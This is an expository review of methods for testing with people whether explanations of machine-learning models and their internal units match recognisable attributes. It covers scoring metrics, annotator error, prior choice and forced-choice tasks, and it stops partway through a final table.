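# Testing whether model explanations match attributes that people recognise: methods and pitfalls of human-grounded studies

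## What human-grounded evaluation tests

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations of machine-learning models on people, usually those with no special training. The tasks are simple, such as looking at a few images and saying what they have in common, or reading a description and deciding whether it fits. Many explanation methods produce claims in everyday terms, such as "this model relies on the ears", and researchers run these tests to check whether other people see the same feature.

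For example, *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper by researchers at Google, examined a model that classifies photographs of faces by perceived age. Its method edits one facial feature at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes. When participants described the edit with the largest average effect, they all used the word "glasses", so the finding, in short, is that the classifier relies on glasses.

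That short version combines two kinds of result. A computer measured the shift in the classifier's output, and people supplied the word "glasses", which no measurement on the classifier could have supplied. Neither result is about people's actual ages, and the paper stresses that the effects may reflect biases in the classifier's training.

### Explanations, attributes and units

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of how a model reasons, works or behaves in terms people can understand. This includes the phrase "wears glasses", a set of example photographs, an edited face, or a heat map, which colours the parts of an image according to how much they affected the model's output.

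An attribute is a property of an input that people can recognise and usually name, such as wearing glasses. Many papers use the term "concept" instead, often without defining it. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a common fault in the field.

Some explanations describe a whole classifier, and others describe one unit inside it. A unit is a neuron, or a direction in the model's internal activity, that gives a single number for each input. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often collect its top-activating inputs, which are the images or texts that produce the highest numbers. If the top twenty photographs for a unit in the age classifier all show people wearing glasses, the obvious guess is that the unit responds to glasses.

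Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes guesses of this sort hard. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to get around the problem by splitting a model's internal activity into many units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. The model's activity on one input is a list of numbers x. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list h, one number per latent, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

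h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network learns the W and b terms. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the latents, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Neither term measures whether people would recognise what a latent represents, so a latent can contribute well to the reconstruction and still match no recognisable attribute. Researchers therefore ask annotators whether it matches one.

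### Who judges, and on what task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use. Researchers still use their scheme. Their main advice was to match the kind of evaluation to the claim.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users while they do their real work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes one such test, in which fraud analysts at an online retailer accepted or declined real payment transactions after seeing a model's risk score and an explanation. This kind of evaluation demands the most resources, since it requires experts' time and access to a working system, but it is the only kind that directly supports the claim that an explanation helps those people do that job. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental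 Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports a study with expert users, their intended task and real data, in which popular general-purpose explanation methods proved ineffective.

In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the real task that keeps its essence. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking them to pick the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or to say what would have to change for the output to change. They recommend this kind of evaluation for general claims about the quality of an explanation. For example, the claim that people can see that certain edits add glasses can be tested without experts.

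Participant payments for human-grounded studies can be modest. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) paid 200 crowd workers $2 each for about seven minutes, or $400 before fees. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) paid $10.50 an hour and needed 42 people for its intruder and rating tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls human studies "usually expensive". That is probably fair if one counts the weeks of design, piloting and ethics approval, but the payments alone are a weak reason not to run a study.

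Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human experiment at all. A computed quantity stands in for people's judgement: the length of the explanation, say, or the drop in the model's confidence when a program deletes the highlighted words. It is cheap and fast, and it supports claims about that quantity. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the quantity tracks what people understand. For sparse autoencoders on images, practice has run ahead of that advice. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, observe that existing evaluations mostly use proxy metrics or the researchers' own inspection. (They call their alternative "human-grounded" because it compares latents with labels that people wrote earlier. It involves no new human experiment, so in Doshi-Velez and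 Kim's scheme it would count as functionally-grounded.)

Results on a simplified task may not carry over to a real one. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food exceeded a given percentage of fat. The AI justified its answers with either similar plates or a list of ingredients. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the similar plates. Participants who had to judge the food themselves, with the AI's help, trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but they caught the AI's mistakes better with the similar plates. Although the study covers only one domain and one simulated AI, it is enough to show that a preference on a simplified task should not be treated as evidence of usefulness.

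### Three questions that studies run together

Even within human-grounded evaluation, "people found it interpretable" can answer quite different questions:

- Can people recognise the attribute shown? Given the edited faces, do they see glasses?
- Does the description fit the unit's behaviour? If the label is "glasses", is the unit active on faces with glasses and quiet on the rest, including faces outside the top twenty?
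- Do people learn something true about the model? Having seen the explanation, can they tell what the classifier will do with a new face, or what misleads it?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests only whether people recognise a pattern. Sixteen students each spent about two hours looking at visualisations of units and marking whether each one was interpretable ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No"). A "Yes" means that the student saw a pattern, but does not show whether other students saw the same one. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants said whether each candidate concept was recognisable and then described it in one or two words, so that the researchers could compute how similar the descriptions were. Even high agreement would show only that people see the same thing in the pictures. To test what people have learned about a model, *Understanding AI from the Inside*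 recommends asking them to predict its behaviour on new inputs and comparing their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation.

### Recognisable, plausible, faithful

Three properties correspond loosely to these questions, and confusing them leads to serious mistakes. Recognisability is how reliably people can pick out or name the attribute that an explanation shows. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the other two, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does to reach its output.

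Whether people can name the attribute an edit changes is a separate question from whether the edit is faithful to the model. Suppose an edit that adds glasses also darkens the skin around the eyes, and the classifier reacts only to the darkening. Every participant will still write "glasses", so the attribute is recognisable but the explanation is wrong about the model. Now suppose an edit adds glasses to some faces and thins the hair on others, and both changes affect the classifier's output. This edit is faithful, but nobody can give it a single name.

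An explanation's plausibility can also differ from its faithfulness to the model. Most people told that an age classifier relies on wrinkles and grey hair will believe it, because they judge age that way themselves, even if the classifier actually relies on glasses. An explanation that correctly names glasses may get a low rating because glasses seem a silly reason. The annotator has then blamed the explanation for a fault in the model. Nauta and colleagues found several earlier papers raising the concern that an unreasonable-looking explanation may result from an error in either the model or the explanation method, and that people can't tell which by inspecting the explanation.

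Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, since it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. Language models have made this situation common. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

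Training can also make explanations more plausible with little improvement in the model itself. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures with planted misleading cues and pushed the models' heat maps towards the object that a person would look at. Agreement between heat map and object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy when the cues were no longer informative rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the object raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

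Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from such arguments that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need an explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's performance is not a reliable test either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights was faithful.

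The rule is convincing for opinions, but less so for tasks in which the model's own behaviour determines the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg list one such task, forward simulation, among the ways to check an explanation against a model. If people who have been told "glasses" predict the age classifier's output on new faces better than people who have been told nothing, then "glasses" carries some true information about the classifier. The punctuation trick could still make an explanation pass this test, because an annotator who knows the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and has noticed what the punctuation means, can work out the model's output without learning how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which helps because no explanation short of the full model would pass an all-or-nothing test.

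### How often researchers ask people

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, though the estimated share depends a great deal on how one counts. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest figure. The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement in the evaluation. The team read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study of some kind.

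The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. A paper reached the reading stage only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" directly or almost directly before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". The Buçinca paper reports two online experiments on people and has "Explainable AI" in its title, but no phrase in its title or abstract fits the pattern, so the search would have left it among the 18,001 papers that nobody read. Other papers run a study but don't mention it in the abstract. For this reason, the screeners for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) kept abstracts that never mentioned a user study if the results sounded as though one had taken place. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure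 only to 7%.

Nauta and colleagues got a much higher number by reading 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found a user study in 22% of them, a share that stayed roughly level over the years. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, so application-grounded evaluation appeared in about 5% of all the papers.

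The newest count falls in between. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and 11% claimed a user study. For 2025 papers at the main computer vision and language-processing conferences, the share was between 19% and 20%. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but that is a small sample for judging its accuracy on any single question. Still, between one in ten and one in five papers seems about right for the leading conferences. The Scopus figure covers a far more mixed literature.

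The number of studies also makes the field look stronger than it is, because some of the studies are poor. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Many others only asked participants to say whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or to choose between the new explanation and one with obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors. A participant could answer "yes" to the age classifier's explanation without noticing the glasses.

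## Studies that ask whether a description fits

The usual way to test a description of a unit is to show annotators its top-activating inputs next to a phrase and ask whether the phrase fits. Some studies collect a yes or no for each image and report the share of yeses. Others collect a single rating for the whole group. Computer-vision researchers were running such studies by 2015. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes this as perhaps still the most common way to evaluate descriptions of neurons.

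This design takes little annotation time, because annotators need to look at only a handful of images per unit. It also catches descriptions that are plainly wrong. If a unit's top images all show dogs, for example, annotators will reject "staircase". But annotators see only images that strongly activate the unit, so they can confirm that those images show the attribute but can't tell whether thousands of others also show it without strongly activating the unit.

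### Why a poor description can get a perfect rating

Oikarinen and colleagues put the objection in terms of two lists. One holds the unit's activity on every image in a data set, and the other records which of those images show the described attribute. Almost every published score for a description, human or automated, is some function of these two lists. When annotators judge only the top images, the score is the share of highly active images that show the attribute. Statisticians call this recall, if they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Precision is then the share of images with the attribute on which the unit is active. (Some papers treat the unit as a detector of the attribute instead. That swaps the names, so the result of a top-image study sometimes appears in print as "precision".)

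Suppose a data set of 1,000 images has 400 that show animals. Of these, 100 show dogs, 10 of the dogs are dalmatians, and 3 of the dalmatians are puppies. A unit has activity 1 on the ten dalmatians and 0 on everything else. Besides recall and precision, two other scores are useful here. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that are both active and described by the number that are either. Correlation uses the whole of both lists:

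ρ = (1/N) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here a_i is the unit's activity on image i, c_i is 1 if the image shows the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. For "animal", the numerator is 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.006. The standard deviations are 0.0995 and 0.49, so the correlation is 0.12.

| Description | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
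|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 400 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| dog | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| dalmatian | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dalmatian puppy | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Asking whether a description fits penalises descriptions that are too narrow but not those that are too broad. An attentive annotator who sees the ten dalmatians next to the word "animal" will answer yes ten times. Hiring more annotators or paying them better would not change this, because those answers are correct. "Dalmatian puppy" scores lower because it doesn't fit seven of the ten images.

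Descriptions are often too broad. A unit may be active only for birds in flight, while its label is "bird". The images that activate a unit most may also share an attribute that has little to do with it, so that many other images with that attribute don't activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that this also partly explains a well-known illusion from a 2021 study of units in BERT, a language model. Judged by their top inputs in one data set, the units seemed to have a clear meaning, but in another they seemed to do something completely different.

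*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had already set a stricter standard for language models. A description passes its observational test if the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the described concept. Examining only top-activating inputs cannot show whether the neuron activates on all of those texts.

### Two checks on the score

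To find better scores than recall, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each of 18 scores fell when they deliberately damaged a correct description. In the Missing Labels Test, they started with the list of images that show the right attribute and deleted each entry with probability one half, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they added randomly chosen images until the list was about twice as long, to imitate a description that is too broad. They ran both tests on real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their attribute perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every test.

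The results for the real units include these:

| Score | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in mean activity | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
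| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, intersection over union (IoU), the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), cosine similarity, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

Most of the failures happen because the attribute is rare. Adding ten wrong images to the ten dalmatians lowers accuracy, the share of all images on which description and unit agree, only from 1 to 0.99, because 980 of the 1,000 images still have neither the label nor any activity. AUC, the chance that an active image outranks an inactive one, drops only to 0.995, but correlation drops to 0.70 and IoU to 0.5. If the attribute were present in 400 images and 400 wrong ones were added, accuracy would fall to 0.6, which is easy to notice. In the simulations, every score except recall passed the Extra Labels Test for units active on more than a tenth of inputs.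 Units in sparse autoencoders are designed to be active on very few inputs, so the choice of score matters a great deal for them.

Correlation also fails on a mixture of top and random inputs, which researchers have often used to score descriptions of language-model units automatically. When ten random images, four of which show animals, are added to the ten dalmatians, "animal" correlates with the unit at 0.65, up from 0.12, because the unit is active on half of the sample but only 1% of all images. Oikarinen and colleagues think this effect explains why Huang and colleagues found relatively low F1-scores for descriptions that had done very well on the mixture. Sampling this way is harmless as long as the later calculation corrects for it.

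Random labels are an artificial error, since no real description covers dalmatians and a random set of lorries and kitchens. However, replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave essentially the same results. Another comparison used units whose correct description was already known. It measured how well each score ranked correct pairings of unit and description above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88, recall 0.67, and correlation on the mixture of top and random inputs 0.66. This ranking is weaker evidence than the sanity checks, because most of the units came from the final layer, where each one stands for a class the model learned to predict, and units deeper inside a model may well behave differently.

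Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but it changes when a constant is added to the unit's activity, even though this doesn't change what the unit responds to. All 18 scores concern what makes a unit active, and none measures its effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues test this separately by intervening on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept's effect.

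### Labels beyond the top images

In 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a score that passes both checks. The obstacle was the cost of labelling, because computing a correlation requires someone to judge whether each image shows the attribute, and almost all the answers are "no".

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the problem without more human labels. Annotators judge the top images as usual, which gives recall. An image generator then produces new pictures from the description, and the share that activates the unit gives precision. For "animal", the generator would produce cats, horses and fish, the unit would be inactive on nearly all of them, and the F1-score would be near 0.05 despite perfect recall. The method assumes that the generator draws what the description means and that the unit responds to generated pictures as it does to photographs.

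Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, estimated the correlation directly from human labels. Annotators recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a description and 15 images and selected the images that showed the attribute. A judgement on one image cost 0.4 cents. Labelling a data set of 50,000 images for one description still costs about $600, and a study of a few thousand units could reach $1 million.

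A random sample would be cheaper, but most of it would be wasted. If 50 of the 50,000 images show dalmatians, a random 180 will usually contain none. The study therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. It works as follows:

1. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, estimates which images show the attribute.
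2. Each image gets a probability of selection proportional to the size of its estimated contribution to the correlation, |(a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c)|, up to scaling. Images with high activity and images that seem to show the attribute both come up often.
3. The researchers mix this with plain random sampling, at a weight of 0.2, so that every image keeps some chance of selection.
4. Annotators label the selected images.
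5. In the final calculation each image counts in proportion to p/q, its chance under plain random sampling divided by its actual chance. An image that was 100 times likelier than usual to appear counts for a hundredth as much.

The mixing in step 3 limits the effect of SigLIP's errors. Because q is never less than 0.2p, no image can count for more than five times its ordinary share. Importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

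Results for individual units varied widely around that average. With 180 images per unit, guided sampling reduced the typical error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for units whose attribute SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For units whose attribute SigLIP detected barely better than chance, the error was 27% with or without guided sampling. This is awkward because human judgement is most needed for attributes that a model can't detect.

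### Rare attributes and careless answers

The study estimated that its annotators gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. This error rate is a minor problem for a common attribute, but for a rare one the errors can overwhelm the result.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, ten of which show dalmatians, an annotator who errs on 23% of images regardless of content would mark about 8 of the 10 dalmatians and about 228 of the other 990 images. An image that one annotator marks "present" therefore shows a dalmatian only 3% of the time. If two annotators independently mark the same image, it shows a dalmatian 10% of the time, and if three do, 27%. Four must mark an image before it is more likely than not to show a dalmatian.

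The effect on the score is just as bad. With this annotator's labels, the correct description, "dalmatian", correlates with the unit at only 0.13. "Animal" earned 0.12 from annotators who made no mistakes. (With the same error rate "animal" would fall to 0.07, so the order of the two survives, but the gap is now small enough for a modest sample to hide.)

Majority voting among three annotators helps less than one might expect. It brings the error rate down from 23% to 13%, which still leaves some 133 false dalmatians, and the correct description scores 0.21. *Beyond Top Activations* instead pools ratings with Bayes' rule. If k of m annotators say "present", each errs at rate η, and π is the probability of the attribute before anyone has looked, then

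P(present | ratings) = π(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) / [π(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) + (1 − π)η^k (1 − η)^(m−k)]

Each "present" vote multiplies the odds by (1 − η)/η, which is about 3.3 when η is 0.23, and each "absent" vote divides them by the same number. When π is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and three "present" votes raise them to about 38 to 99, which is the 27% probability given above. The pooled label is this probability, so an image with three "present" votes counts for much more than an image with two, whereas majority voting would treat them alike. For the dalmatians, this pooling raises the score of the correct description to about 0.36.

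Importance sampling also helps, because it selects more images that are likely to show the attribute. If half the images displayed show it, a single "present" answer is correct 77% of the time. The remaining risk is mistakes on the few images drawn at random, which can carry up to five times the ordinary weight.

A uniform error rate of 23% is too high for easy cases, such as telling a lorry from a dalmatian. Most errors occur on ambiguous images and vague descriptions. The researchers also tried letting the rate vary from image to image, but this did slightly worse, so they kept the uniform rate. Carelessness clearly causes some of the errors, because when three of the researchers labelled a sample of the same images, they agreed with one another far more than the crowd workers did.

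In a simulation with 23% error, random sampling with majority voting needed 40 times as many judgements as the combined method to reach the same accuracy. The full study used three annotators and 180 images for each of 1,000 pairs of a unit and a description, and cost $2,160. The researchers estimated the cost of the older approach at about $90,000.

### How much of the result is human

The study could set π, the probability before anyone has looked, to either a flat 5% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for each image. The headline results use SigLIP's estimate, which gave lower error than the flat prior at the same cost in a test on ten units with known labels.

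It also gives SigLIP's estimate a lot of weight. If SigLIP puts the chance of a dalmatian at 1% and all three annotators say "present", the pooled label is only 27%. Three annotators who agree can raise the label above 50% only if SigLIP's estimate was above about 2.6%. This is a problem when SigLIP is wrong, for example when it has mistaken a dalmatian for a cow.

The choice of prior affected the comparison of methods too. The study tested five ways of generating descriptions, on 100 units from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. MAIA and DnD use large language models to write their descriptions. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are simpler. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of attributes, but was limited to one attribute here. These are the average correlations:

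| Method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, flat prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. The researchers plausibly attribute this to its being the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of a unit's activity, while the language-model methods concentrate on the top inputs and tend to produce overly specific descriptions. The size of its lead depends on the prior. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant on both classifiers with SigLIP's estimates but on neither with the flat prior, which leaves the two practically level on ViT-B-16. The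 lower rankings also change, with INVERT moving from fourth to second on ResNet-50 and MAIA from last to third on ViT-B-16.

The version of Linear Explanations in the study uses SigLIP to produce its descriptions. If SigLIP wrongly detects an attribute in certain images, the method may choose a description based on that error, and the prior will then push the labels towards the same error. This could explain the higher scores, but they may still come mostly from the prior reducing noise, as intended. The results don't show which explanation is right. Switching the prior to SigLIP 2 left the ranking much the same, but a newer model from the same family is likely to make many of the same errors. A prior from an unrelated model would be a better test.

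More human ratings would be better still. In the test on ten units, SigLIP alone did best when the budget allowed fewer than about 100 ratings per description, the mixture did best between 100 and 1,000, and human ratings with a flat prior did best above 1,000. The main study collected 540. Collecting more than 1,000 would have cost a little over $4,000 instead of $2,160, which seems a reasonable price for a result that can be called a human judgement.

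All the scores are low, which the researchers take as a sign that description methods, or the models themselves, need to improve. Annotator error must account for some of this, since even a flawless description of a rare attribute can score 0.36 under this kind of pooling. But it can't account for all of it, because Linear Explanations still averaged only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B-16 when SigLIP supplied the labels instead of people.

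### Rating descriptions singly or side by side

Most studies take less trouble than this and ask for a rating on a scale. The wording of the question can then make up for some of what the images leave out. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) had 100 people rate descriptions that joined several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Participants rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of each description's concepts were aligned with the highlighted parts of the images, how many were at the right level of detail, and how many were relevant to the model's task.

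One of the models classified bird species. An older method with a fixed vocabulary tended to describe its units with words such as "bird" and "animal", while La Rosa and Gilpin's own method could draw on species, colours and body parts. The older method scored higher on alignment (3.83 against 3.32), and the two were nearly equal on level of detail (3.22 against 3.27). Only the question about relevance clearly favoured La Rosa and Gilpin's method (2.59 against 4.30). A study that had asked only whether the concepts appear in the images would have favoured the vaguer method. La Rosa and Gilpin remark that non-experts find it difficult to mark down the label "bird". The scores for level of detail are consistent with this, since that question gave participants a clear reason to mark down vague labels and the older method still scored almost as high.

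Relevance is a risky substitute for fit, though. Every image in the bird data set shows a bird, so the description "bird" doesn't help tell species apart, and participants were right to call it irrelevant. But some units in the model may respond to birds in general, and "bird" is the correct description of those units even if its relevance score is low.

Comparing descriptions side by side is another way to expose vagueness. An annotator who sees only "bird" above ten pictures of woodpeckers has no reason to object. If "woodpecker" appears next to it, the difference is obvious even to someone who knows little about birds. Side-by-side comparison also avoids the problem that annotators use rating scales differently. But it doesn't measure how good the chosen description is, because annotators will still choose the better of two bad ones. The result also depends on which descriptions are compared,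 and Suh and colleagues found that some studies compared their new explanation with one that had obvious flaws.

If annotators see only top-activating images, a side-by-side comparison can favour a description that is too narrow, because they will choose the one that matches those images in most detail. For example, if a unit responds to all birds but its ten strongest responses happen to be to woodpeckers, annotators will wrongly prefer "woodpecker" to "bird". Single ratings of the same images have the opposite problem and favour descriptions that are too broad. Adding images on which the unit is weakly active or inactive helps in both cases, and makes a comparison a good way to choose between two close candidates.

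Ratings of satisfaction or trust are even further from testing whether a description fits. In Buçinca and colleagues' work, participants preferred one kind of explanation but caught more of the AI's mistakes with another. A study that uses such ratings should include a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no content, such as "the unit responds to these images because they contain the features it detects". If annotators trust it about as much as the real explanations, their ratings reflect the presence of an explanation and are weak evidence of its quality.

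The same idea works for ratings of fit, where the control is a real description taken from another unit. "Dalmatian" should get high ratings on its own unit's top images and very low ratings on other units' top images. "Animal" would also get high ratings on the top images of units that respond to cats, horses or fish, so the gap between its own unit and the others would be much smaller. This control needs only a few more ratings per description, and it gives some indication of vagueness even when a study can show only top-activating images.

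## Studies that ask people to pick the matching or odd example

In a forced-choice study, annotators look at a few inputs that activate a unit and then pick, from a fixed set of options, the one that matches them or the one that doesn't belong. They don't have to describe the attribute, so a vague label can't be counted as correct, and they don't have to rate anything on a scale. In most of these studies, the unit's activity determines which answer is correct.

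There are exceptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), three annotators compared the 16 top-activating images of one unit with those of another and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". This avoids the scale, but the answer is still an opinion. (The researchers wanted opinions, to see whether an automatic score agreed with them.)

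When there is a correct answer, the number of options sets the score that guessing would earn: 50% with two options, 20% with five. If an annotator knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score p with n options is

p = k + (1 − k)/n, so k = (p − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

If annotators either know the answer or guess at random, a score of 60% means they know the answer 20% of the time with two options, but 50% of the time with five. This is only a rough guide, because annotators can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. Someone who always rules out three of five options and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average.

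### The word that doesn't belong

The intruder task comes from research on topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents without human labels. A topic model represents each theme as a list of probabilities over words. Researchers used to print the most probable words and assert that they made sense. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) used the intruder task to test that claim in *Reading Tea Leaves*.

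The annotators saw six words in random order. Five were the topic's most probable words. The sixth, the intruder, had a low probability in this topic but a high one in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people pick "apple". In the set car, teacher, platympus, agile, blue, Zaire, the words have no clear connection, so people choose more or less at random and find the intruder about 17% of the time.

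Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each task. The correlated topic model generally predicted the words of unseen documents best, but workers did worst on its topics. Models that predicted better tended to get lower human scores. Researchers had been using prediction to choose between topic models, so this result was a good argument for asking people.

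The wrong answers are also worth keeping, because the score alone can't show whether a topic has one odd word or is made of random words. One topic's most probable words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder. The topic therefore scored below chance, although the other four words clearly belong together.

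### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a forced-choice task to study units in an image classifier. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activated a unit, and the other side showed nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that would activate it strongly.

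Participants answered correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were ordinary photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until the unit's activity is very high. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, participants were close to chance. The researchers mainly wanted to test the synthetic images, which supporters argued capture what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs can, and had included photographs only as a baseline.

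Those figures come from ten people. A second experiment, with 23 people, compared lay participants with those who had experience of this type of image model and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). The sample is too small to rule out a modest gap, but the result suggests that such studies can recruit lay people. Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. With only one reference image, scores fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

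Borowski and colleagues went through the units one by one and wrote that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and that they didn't know how participants had done it.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger models have clearer units. They compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about one million to 400 million images. They drew about 84 units at random from each model, 767 in all, and 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the most recent designs scored slightly lower. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a ten-point gap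 between two models, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so the study can't rule out a small gain from scale.

They collected 133,310 responses on Mechanical Turk and kept 76,000. They rejected 10,570 only because the worker had already taken part, which a technical fault had allowed. The other 46,740 rejected responses, 35% of everything collected, came from workers who failed at least one check on attention or understanding. Those workers still got paid, and the whole experiment cost about $12,000.

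### Neurons compared with learned directions

All the units in that study were single channels of a network, which tend to mix unrelated attributes. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared them with directions from a learned dictionary. (The journal version appeared in 2026.) Sparse autoencoders are one way to learn such a dictionary. This study used another, non-negative matrix factorisation. If each row of a matrix A holds a layer's activity on one image, the method looks for two smaller matrices such that

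A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D

Each column of D is a direction, and Z records how strongly each image activates it.

For each of 80 neurons per model, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activity on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. One group of participants judged the neurons and another judged the matching directions. As before, participants saw nine reference images, nine contrasting images and two options. Across the three online experiments, 392 of the 481 people recruited passed the checks.

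| Experiment | Model | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
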